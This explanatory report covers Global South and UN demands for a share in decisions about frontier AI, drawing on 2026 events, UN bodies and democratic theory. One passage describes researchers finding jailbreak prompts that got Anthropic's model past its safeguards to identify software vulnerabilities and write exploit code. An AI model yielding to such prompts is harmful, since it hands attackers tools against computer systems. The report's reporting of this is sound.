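# The UN and Global South demand for a say in decisions about advanced AI

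## Who decides about advanced AI now, and who is asking for a say?

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and those that developers are building to surpass them. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these systems. They and their governments decide whether to train the next system, how fast to go, and who may use it. The United Nations (UN), China and many developing countries say the rest of the world should share in these decisions, though they mean different things by this.

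The developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific are often called the "Global South", a political label with no official list of members. At the UN, most of them negotiate as the Group of 77 and China, a bloc that now has well over 77 members. Their numbers matter most in the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly can set up bodies and call conferences, but it cannot order a state or a company to do anything about AI. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders on peace and security, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can block a decision.

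"A say" can therefore mean a voice, which lets a country be heard before others decide; a vote, which makes its position count in the decision; or a veto, which lets it stop the decision. Two episodes from 2026 show how little of any of these most countries now have.

### Two decisions in 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a small number of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the order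 came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, reported only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", meaning a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Every model it tried could write the exploit, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If these results are right, the order did not keep that particular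 capability from anyone, but they come from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted.

The hold lasted a little under three weeks. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the terms in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. During the same weeks, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

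Anthropic wrote that the US government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that it does so through a fair and transparent process laid down in law. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. The hold also prompted calls in India for home-built models. Anthropic describes working with the US government, Amazon and other partners to end the hold, but mentions no foreign government taking part, although the order was about foreigners.

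The company itself made the second decision. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he gave two main reasons. One was better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The other was better alignment, which means getting the model to behave as people intend. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is not good enough, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using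 that model in research on still stronger ones, a step that *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as experimental.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Outsiders will find that hard to judge. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. The independent evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit may be able to tell, but a foreign ministry cannot.

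Even if the delay is exactly what Amodei says it is and makes everyone a little safer, no one outside Anthropic could have ordered it or could prolong it. Karpf (2026) raised this problem in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown, arguing that Anthropic was an odd choice of referee because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei does not want to decide alone either. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated a plan in which companies admit evaluators, "democratic governments and industry" together govern the pace, and the United States seeks coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The plan does not specify whether those governments would include a democracy with no frontier company, such as Barbados.

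### Who has the machines

Anthropic and Washington could make these decisions because the model, the company and much of the necessary hardware were American. Compute, the specialised computing power for training and running AI systems, is a rough measure of how far this holds in general. The best recent figures are in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The Panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and UN News (2026) describes its role as scientific, not regulatory.

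In 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China 15%, and the rest of the world 10%. These shares are based on where the machines are located, not who owns or rents them. US institutions produced 59 "notable" AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and everyone else 13. China made about a third of the notable models while hosting less than a sixth of the large-scale compute, so its compute share alone understates its position. Private companies made 91% of the notable models. The Panel concludes that many decisions about training data, safeguards, access and release "sit inside private firms".

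A few other places have some control over the process. ASML in Europe makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in East Asia makes the chips. The Panel lists both, along with the American chip designer NVIDIA, among suppliers with 80% or more of a world market. A government that hosts such a supplier has close to a veto over hardware, if it is willing to accept the consequences of using it. No African or Latin American company is on the Panel's list.

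### The count of 118 countries

Making rules is a separate matter from making models, and here the usual figure is 118. It comes from the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the UN formed in October 2023 to recommend ways of governing AI internationally. The Advisory Body took seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, each spanning more than one region, and counted which countries were party to them:

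- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by ministers of the G7, seven rich democracies (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, in Britain (2023)
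- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the second (2024)

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven initiatives, while 118 countries were party to none. Participation differed sharply between the UN's regional groups.

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
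| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

The first of these two numbers is partly an artefact of the sample. Only G7 members could endorse the G7 statement, so no other country could have endorsed all seven texts, and the seven countries that did are the G7 members. Removing the G7 statement from the sample would not change the second number, 118, because every G7 member also endorsed the other texts.

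The Advisory Body counted endorsements, mostly of declarations and principles, which are different from influence over advanced AI. Italy has a perfect score and China does not, yet no one would conclude that Italy has more influence over how the technology develops. Canada and France also have perfect scores and were present when the Bletchley Declaration took shape, but that gave neither a vote on Fable 5, and the June order covered their nationals exactly as it covered everyone else's.

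The sample also omits regional efforts, such as those of the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and does not count a country as taking part merely because it belongs to the African Union or the European Union. It leaves out a 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, and two UN General Assembly resolutions from 2024. A country among the 118 may therefore have done a good deal on AI in other settings. The United Nations panel, citing the UN's trade and development agency, describes the 118 countries as "not engaged in major AI governance discussions", which is a stronger claim than the original count can support.

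It is also out of date, because the sample ends with Seoul in May 2024. Later summits in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 included governments from well beyond the earlier group, so including their declarations would probably give a smaller number. In July 2026 the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

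But the group involved in decisions about the most advanced systems has stayed small. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) lists two initiatives from the autumn of 2026. Norway and Finland issued a call for the control of frontier models, which 32 states (about a sixth of the UN's membership) and the European Commission had signed by late November. A summit hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, produced the other, backed by 17 states and 10 AI developers.

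### What governments asked for in September 2026

Heads of state and ministers address the General Assembly each September. In 2026 they brought up AI in 128 of 194 statements, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, later put the number of leaders who raised concerns about it at 135. Neither figure separates the speakers who asked for a share in decisions from those who did not. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects passages from a selection of eleven governments. Speeches to the Assembly commit governments to little, but these passages are enough to show that "a greater say" covers several different requests.

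Barbados made the most general demand. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that AI will affect every state and so needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". This would give each state a voice, and perhaps a vote, but not a veto. Barbados could take part in a negotiation and be outvoted, and the resulting rules would still meet Mottley's standard. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, similarly said that developing nations should have an equal voice on AI, as on climate change (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026).

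President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye went further and called for a UN convention on AI. A convention is a treaty, so unlike declarations such as Bletchley's, it could create binding law. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. Even if every government helped write the convention, the United States or China could decline to join, and the rules would then apply to most other countries but not to a main developer of advanced AI.

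South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo base their claim on supplying minerals, whereas Mottley argues that those whom a technology affects should help govern it. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules, and tied this to the continent's critical minerals and to the aim of processing more of them at home. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the Congolese prime minister, linked AI infrastructure to minerals including cobalt. Only countries with such minerals can use this argument, so Barbados could not. The minerals may give these countries some leverage, as ASML does for Europe, but neither speaker threatened to withhold anything in the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix collected.

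The Congolese government also wants resources. It backed a proposed fund for capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, similarly asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. A country could receive all of this and still have no part in deciding what Anthropic trains next. Resources still affect how much it can contribute, because a government that cannot test a model has little to add to a discussion of whether the model is safe. Gill, previewing a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados, said that many countries cannot do such testing. He also said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, compared with six in low-income countries. At the Security Council, the Congolese foreign minister,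 Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, rejected "the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" for developing countries.

In the same Security Council session, Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, addressed the slowdown that Amodei and others had proposed. He said Pakistan takes the calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", in which a few countries or companies control who gets the technology. The June order is an example of how this could happen, because its stated purpose was safety but it treated people differently by nationality.

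Other governments were less interested in restraint. Speaking on behalf of Nigeria's president, Vice President Kashim Shettima said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that AI could be used in war, but pointed to its uses in health care, education, agriculture and government. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke of each nation's right to develop its own models and deploy them according to its own goals. That is a demand for a say over AI at home, and it is hard to reconcile with any common rule about what others may build. Jaishankar did promise to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South.

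Argentina's position is the furthest from Barbados's. President Javier Milei argued that government control over AI innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. He promised tax incentives, limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents, and no preemptive regulation. He would rather governments made fewer decisions about advanced AI, and was not asking for a share in the global ones. Giving more countries a vote would therefore not reliably lead to more cautious decisions. On a proposal to slow the most capable systems, Argentina might well side with the companies that want to continue, and Nigeria and India could not be counted on to oppose them.

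## Why should countries that do not build advanced AI have a say?

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the report by the United Nations Advisory Body, makes a fuller case than speeches to the General Assembly have room for. Its first argument is about fairness, and holds that people should have some control over what others do to them. Its second is about effectiveness, and holds that limits on AI will fail unless most countries support them. A reader can accept either argument and reject the other, and they support different kinds of say.

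### The argument from fairness

The Advisory Body wrote that leaving AI to a few developers and their host countries would be "deeply unfair", because most people would bear the effects without any say in the decisions. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Decisions about advanced AI impose serious effects on people almost everywhere.
2. People on whom others impose serious effects should have a say in the decisions that cause them.
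3. Most people now have no say in decisions about advanced AI.
4. So the arrangements should change to give them one.

The first premise is partly a forecast. Some effects have already happened, as when the June order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. The larger effects that people argue about, such as mass unemployment or AI systems escaping human control, have not. But imposing a risk on people already affects them. A country that builds a nuclear reactor on its border exposes its neighbours to danger from the day the reactor starts, even if it never leaks.

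Any government can regulate AI on its own territory, but not outside it. The Advisory Body pointed out that leading AI companies often have more influence over how people use AI than most countries acting alone. The dispute is about how little say countries have over AI developed elsewhere. Barbados, for example, has almost no say in what a company trains in California.

That leaves the second premise, which political theorists have argued over for decades.

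### Does being affected by a decision create a right to a say in it?

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim of Roman law. The American theorist Robert Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it had strange implications. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should take part in US elections because the results affected them so much.

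In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin argued that the principle, taken to its logical conclusion, gives everyone in the world a say. The natural reading includes only the people a decision actually affects, but who they are depends on what is decided. Suppose a company is choosing whether to release a model. Releasing it may harm hospitals that criminals then use it to attack, and withholding it may harm patients it would have helped. Nobody could tell who was entitled to take part until the company had chosen. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. Someone must also choose which options to consider, and since almost anything could be an option, anyone could be affected.

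Goodin accepts that this would give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, replies that the principle was wanted to separate those who may vote on a matter from those who may not, and Goodin's version does not do this. Goodin's version is also a poor guide to who should decide when humanity cannot decide together. It does not follow that a nation should decide instead of a town, because the reasons against a decision by all humanity may also count against one by the nation.

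Goodin answers by separating who votes from what they vote on. He argues in *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) that an ideal world would have no limits on who votes but would still limit what they vote on. His later essay "Proximity Principle, Adieu", in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), discusses two such limits: public decisions should stay out of a private realm, and local bodies should decide whatever they can handle well. Under these limits, a Kenyan has no claim to vote on a school in Minnesota. Training a frontier model is harder to treat as a local matter, because no local body can contain its effects.

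The case for a wider say over AI requires much less than Goodin's ideal. It concerns one class of decisions, and it could count only grave effects that people cannot avoid. Mark Warren proposes a similar limit in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, counting only essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Even Lagerspetz allows that a much weaker version of the principle may be defensible.

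But any threshold for how much a decision must affect a country before that country gets a say should also apply outside AI. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, borrowing can become more expensive in Ghana, which has no seat at the Federal Reserve. Either Ghana should have one, or AI is different in some relevant way. The most plausible difference is that some of the harms people fear from advanced AI would be irreversible and would reach everyone. The fairness argument is therefore strongest for those who take catastrophic risk seriously, and a government that dismisses such fears as paranoia has a weaker claim to a say over the AI systems others train.

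Other critics doubt that the case for giving people a say should start from their being affected. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that the case for global democracy leaves it unclear what is wrong with being affected. Joseph Carens, writing about immigration in the volume that Fung and Gray introduce, says that what a state decides matters more than who takes part in the decision. Anna Stilz adds that a vote is weak protection, because a minority can be outvoted, and that giving outsiders influence can undermine a community's right to govern itself.

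Applied to AI, this suggests that foreigners have a right not to be exposed to grave danger, but that the United States would owe them no vote if it respected that right. I think the difficulty is that someone has to judge how grave the danger is, and at present the companies and governments that want to go ahead do most of the judging.

Laura Valentini, in the same volume, bases the claim on contribution. As a non-citizen, she could not vote in Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union. She believes she was entitled to some influence because she had helped to sustain the country's common arrangements, not simply because the result affected her. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo made a similar claim when they pointed to their minerals. The Advisory Body notes that training data also comes from all over the world, so the argument can also apply to countries without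 cobalt. Barbadians have presumably written some of the text used to train models. But each person's contribution is tiny, and it may support a claim to payment better than a claim to a say in decisions.

### Voice, vote, veto or a share of the benefits

Fairness most easily supports giving these countries a voice. Fung and Gray describe weak forms of influence, such as requiring decision-makers to review how their choices affect others. They also describe a modest use of the principle as a "tripwire" that gives a reason to investigate when a decision harms people who have no influence over it. Few of the critics' objections would apply if a company published an assessment of the risks to other countries before a training run and answered their governments' questions, but still made the final decision itself.

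A vote needs a rule for counting as well as a threshold, and the all-affected principle does not clearly favour equal votes. If having a stake entitles people to influence, a bigger stake suggests more influence. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby compare ways of doing this, including two that look little like one state, one vote. One weights each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. The other, from Goodin and Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to distribute among decisions as they like, so a low-lying island could use most of its share on climate and little on AI.

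The Roman maxim that what touches all must be approved by all does not justify giving every country a veto, because blocking a decision affects people too. If any one of 193 governments could stop a model's release, it would also be deciding for patients elsewhere whom the model might have helped, and if it could stop a safety limit, it could keep everyone exposed to the risk. An outright ban on certain systems would need a different basis, such as the fundamental rights that Stilz prefers.

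Because a worldwide vote is impractical, Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* proposes international law to compensate people for harm. Compensation could work for lost jobs, but not for a catastrophe that left nobody able to pay. Lagerspetz holds that only harms can create a right to take part in a decision. On that view, a country that merely misses out on AI's benefits would need another argument, perhaps about just distribution. Bangladesh's request for technology and Barbados's request to shape the rules therefore rest on different grounds, so granting one would not settle the other.

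### A say for states is not a say for people

The fairness argument is about people, but the UN gives its votes to states. The populations below come from Worldometer's *Population by country*, and the shares use the world total of 8.30 billion in INED's *All countries*. Both rely on UN estimates for 2026.

| | Votes in the General Assembly | Population | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 97 least populous members | 97 | 285 million | 3.4% |
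| India | 1 | 1,477 million | 17.8% |
| United States | 1 | 349 million | 4.2% |

The 97 least populous members of the UN General Assembly, from Hungary down to Tuvalu, are a majority of its 193. Together they have fewer people than the United States and about a fifth as many as India. Even the two-thirds majority required on important questions could come from the 129 least populous members, which have about 727 million people, or 8.8% of humanity. The seven most populous states have 51% of humanity and seven votes.

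Such a coalition is unlikely to form, because the 97 include Switzerland, Belarus, Singapore and Libya, which have little in common except size. Unequal voting weights also matter less while countries are asking only for a voice, because a small state can make a good argument without outvoting anyone. If votes became binding, governments could require a double majority, of states and of population, as the European Union does for most of its laws. Counting only population would also be a problem, because India and China would together hold 35% of the votes, while Barbados, with 283,000 people, would hold about 0.003%.

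The present arrangement is hardly more representative. American voters can replace their own government, but their country has only 4.2% of the world's people, and nobody elects the AI companies. The population figures are a good reason to design a vote carefully, but they don't justify keeping the present arrangement.

Undemocratic governments are a harder problem, because no system of weights can make them represent their people. Such a government may represent its population tolerably well on a danger from abroad that threatens everyone in the country, but it will not do so on surveillance, where the government itself is the danger. Terry Macdonald, another contributor to the volume Fung and Gray introduce, argues that communities should be able to bypass governments that serve companies better than citizens. The UN's Dialogue goes a small way towards this by including civil society and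 academics, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

### Do limits on AI need worldwide support?

The argument from effectiveness does not depend on governments owing foreigners anything. The Advisory Body argued that AI rules must be global to prevent arms races and races to the bottom on safety, and to deal with incidents that cross borders. It added that groups of selected countries can undermine their own goals by leaving out states whose cooperation they need. In a footnote, it applied this argument to "red lines", or absolute prohibitions, saying that countries could enforce them only with monitoring and worldwide support.

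The same footnote contains the main difficulty. The cost of building any given AI system falls over time, while the cost of building the most advanced systems rises. A limit on the largest training runs therefore only needs to bind the few who can afford them. The United States and China host about 90% of the computing power of the largest known AI supercomputers, so an agreement between the two could cover most of the frontier, and Tuvalu's signature would not extend that coverage.

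A two-country agreement would have gaps, however. Companies could move their machines to a third country, so Washington and Beijing would need at least the likely hosts and the main chip suppliers to cooperate. Downloadable models are a bigger gap, because once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it, and no government can recall the copies. The two powers could forbid their own companies to publish more, but that would not stop others from reaching the same capabilities later as costs fell.

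How much worldwide support a limit needs depends on what it limits and for how long. Two governments might hold back the next generation of models for some time, but keeping a dangerous capability out of use for decades would take far more governments.

Even then, the argument shows only that other countries must comply, not that they must help decide. Powerful states could pay them or threaten them instead. The Advisory Body describes such a bargain for nuclear energy, in which countries accept inspections and the International Atomic Energy Agency helps them with peaceful nuclear power. By its count, 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements. Governments may well follow rules more faithfully if they helped write them, but that is a plausible guess, and a share of the benefits might secure as much compliance as a vote.

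### Is loss of control only a rich-country worry?

Worldwide support also depends on whether other countries see the same dangers. In May 2024 the office of the UN's technology envoy surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries for the Advisory Body. The experts rated from 1 ("not concerned") to 5 ("very concerned") how worried they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially worse within 18 months.

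"Unintended autonomous actions" by AI systems, a category that included loss of human control, averaged 2.95 among Western respondents, last of the 14 harms, and 3.28 among the rest, second to last. Experts outside the West were, if anything, somewhat more worried about it, but neither group treated it as a priority. Western respondents worried most about damage to the integrity of information (4.28), and the others about states using AI in armed conflict (4.20). Non-Western averages were higher for 12 of the 14 harms.

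These figures do not represent the views of countries. The organisers invited people through their own networks and referrals, so people already close to UN discussions were probably overrepresented. Half the respondents were Western nationals, and 38 of the others lived in Western countries. There were 72 Americans and 14 Chinese. The time horizon was also short, so an expert who expected AI to escape human control in 2030 could consistently have answered "not concerned".

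The survey also predates the events of 2026, including the plans for an AI safety summit in Barbados and the calls for restraint at the UN. Those events suggest that governments are interested, but they do not measure what experts or the public think. The 2024 results make it hard to argue that only rich countries worry about losing control of AI, but they do not show that other countries would make it their top priority.

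### Are universal bodies too slow and too weak?

A forum that includes everyone may still be too slow to make decisions about a fast-moving technology. The UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, held its first two-day session in July 2026, and published an 18-page summary in September. The next session is in May 2027. The June order lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's training delay is due to end months before the Dialogue meets again. Limits on chemical weapons also developed slowly, and the Advisory Body traces them from the Hague Convention of 1899 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

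Bodies open to all countries can still write rules in advance for others to apply quickly. The International Civil Aviation Organization does this for aircraft. Experts from industry and governments develop safety standards, and countries enforce them by restricting access to their markets. The Advisory Body acknowledges that aviation is an easier case, because the technology is well established and civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones.

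Weak agreements are the more serious worry. The NYU Center on International Cooperation observes that the Dialogue's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but also makes it hard to get beyond "the lowest common denominator". Countries could end up agreeing to almost no limits on frontier training, given what Argentina and India said in September.

Smaller groups can achieve more. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money-laundering. Its recommendations became standards, and countries far outside the G7 now damage their reputations if they ignore them. The task force has been effective, but it is also an example of what the fairness argument objects to, since a few rich countries started a system that now puts pressure on everyone else.

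The Advisory Body accepts that selective groups are understandable early on, but wants wider representation as governance matures. For frontier AI, the United States and China could agree on limits first if they heard other governments' objections beforehand and let those governments join later. This would be faster than negotiating among 193 states and fairer than a private deal between two, though most countries would be consulted without getting a vote.

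## What have the UN and China proposed, and how much power would it give?

None of the bodies the UN has set up for AI can stop a company from training or releasing a model, and the experts who designed them did not propose giving them that power. The UN Advisory Body made seven recommendations in *Governing AI for Humanity*. Governments responded first in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement from September 2024, and then in General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025.

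| Recommendation | Purpose | Result in resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Assess AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks | Created |
| Policy dialogue | Bring all governments together twice a year to discuss AI rules | Created, but meets once a year |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards for testing AI | Not created |
| Capacity development network | Link training centres that share expertise, data and compute | Not created; encouragement for existing UN agencies |
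| Global fund | Pay for skills, data and compute where countries lack them | Not created |
| Data framework | Set common principles for AI training data | Not created |
| AI office | Support all of the above from within the UN | Not created; existing UN staff support the first two |

The Advisory Body had also considered an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. It said it did not propose one because nobody had yet made the case for such powers, and because governments had little desire for an expensive new organisation. The second reason was probably decisive, and the first is a little odd because the Advisory Body's terms of reference invited it to make that case itself.

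It did describe three developments, any of which could make stronger powers necessary: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", meaning AI abilities far beyond those of humans. The first condition is easy to meet because it requires only a prospect. A government could reasonably argue that the world has already met it, since Anthropic delayed a training run partly over alignment.

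But nobody has the job of deciding that. The Advisory Body suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question and left any decision to the member states. It also warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for the threat to appear.

### What governments kept and what they dropped

In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments agreed to create the Panel and the Dialogue. ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, a page from the UN's telecommunications agency, lists their four broader commitments on AI: to assess where AI is heading, make national approaches compatible, build capacity in developing countries, and promote transparency and human oversight. None of this obliges an AI company to do anything. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, the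 Compact's wording grew vaguer from draft to draft as negotiators looked for language everyone could accept.

The UN General Assembly set out the details a year later in resolution 79/325 on the two bodies, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution scaled back several of the Advisory Body's proposals. The Advisory Body wanted governments to use the Dialogue to share information about serious AI incidents, but the resolution does not list incidents among its topics. The Body also wanted quarterly research digests from the Panel, but the Assembly asked for one annual report, plus shorter briefs if the Panel thinks them necessary. Brookings lists three briefs due before the next annual report, on the environment, child safety, and how well governance instruments work, but none specifically on whether AI has crossed the Advisory Body's thresholds.

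The Assembly also limited both bodies to the "non-military domain", as governments had already done with the Compact. General-purpose models are hard to classify this way, because a model that finds software flaws for a bank's security team can also find them for an army. A government that does not want to discuss a particular system in the Dialogue can call it military.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus. Negotiating by consensus gives any determined government a lot of power to block wording, but no power to block an AI model. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core priorities of capacity-building and meaningful participation, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The group got bodies it can take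 part in, but no new money for capacity-building.

### Who chooses the Panel, and what can it do?

The Secretary-General holds an open call for candidates and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so Americans and Chinese can together hold at most four of the 40 seats, although their countries host most of the large-scale computing power. No member may work for the UN. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

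António Guterres chose the first Panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The United States called the process "nontransparent" and voted against the appointments, which went ahead anyway. Each government can therefore vote on who sits on the Panel, but no single government can block an appointment.

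The Panel has little power. The Assembly asked it for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and gave it no right to inspect a model or demand documents from a company. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, left policy recommendations out of its first report in July 2026. According to Brookings, they argued that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work on evidence. Leaving them out is reasonable, because the United States and China are more likely to accept a finding about how fast AI is improving if it does not come with an instruction to slow down. But someone else must then turn the finding into policy, and the people best placed to do so are in the governments and companies that already make the decisions about advanced AI.

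Critics doubt that the Panel is independent enough. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues titled their July 2026 article *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*. Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, so their criticism is not simply hostility to the UN.

The resolution gives some grounds for concern. Candidates and sitting members must disclose financial and other conflicts of interest, but disclosing a conflict does not disqualify anyone. The Assembly also told the Secretariat to support the Panel from existing resources, and encouraged companies, states and foundations to make voluntary contributions. Tech Policy Press reported that the UN office behind both bodies had secured only a handful of posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding, and called for clear rules on vetting donors. Contributors' names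 must be public, which helps, but the Panel would still be in an awkward position if it needed an AI company's money to assess that company's products.

### What happened at the Dialogue?

On its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website, the UN promoted the Dialogue as the first time that "every country has a seat at the table of AI". Not every country attended the Geneva session of 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, counted delegations from 163 countries, with over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants in all, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Others put attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. On either count, far more governments took part than in the early AI summits.

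The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access
- gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI
- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life
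- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone

Delegations are unlikely to object to much of this, and none of it settles whether anyone should limit the training of more capable models. The co-chairs write the summary themselves, so it doesn't bind anyone.

Governments also agree less on human rights than they appear to. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns compared governments' statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law. The statement from the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither Türkiye nor Japan mentioned human rights. The scholars thought access to AI technology was the only shared theme that could lead to real commitments. That fits the written consultations before the meeting,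 in which governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. If the Dialogue did produce commitments on access, it would spread the benefits of AI more widely without changing who makes decisions about frontier AI.

Some participants in a later discussion at Brookings, a think tank in Washington, called the event the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape the direction of AI governance, while others found it abstract. At an event in Geneva that the Global Network Initiative helped to organise, participants concluded that international AI forums had not moved from "symbolic inclusion" to real agency for the communities AI affects.

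A smaller body, the AI for Good Global Commission, met in Geneva that same week. ITU launched it with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the head of the software company Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Nigeria, Namibia and Togo, and executives from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. A president on the commission can talk directly to people who make decisions about advanced AI, which most of the 163 delegations could not count on. But the commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

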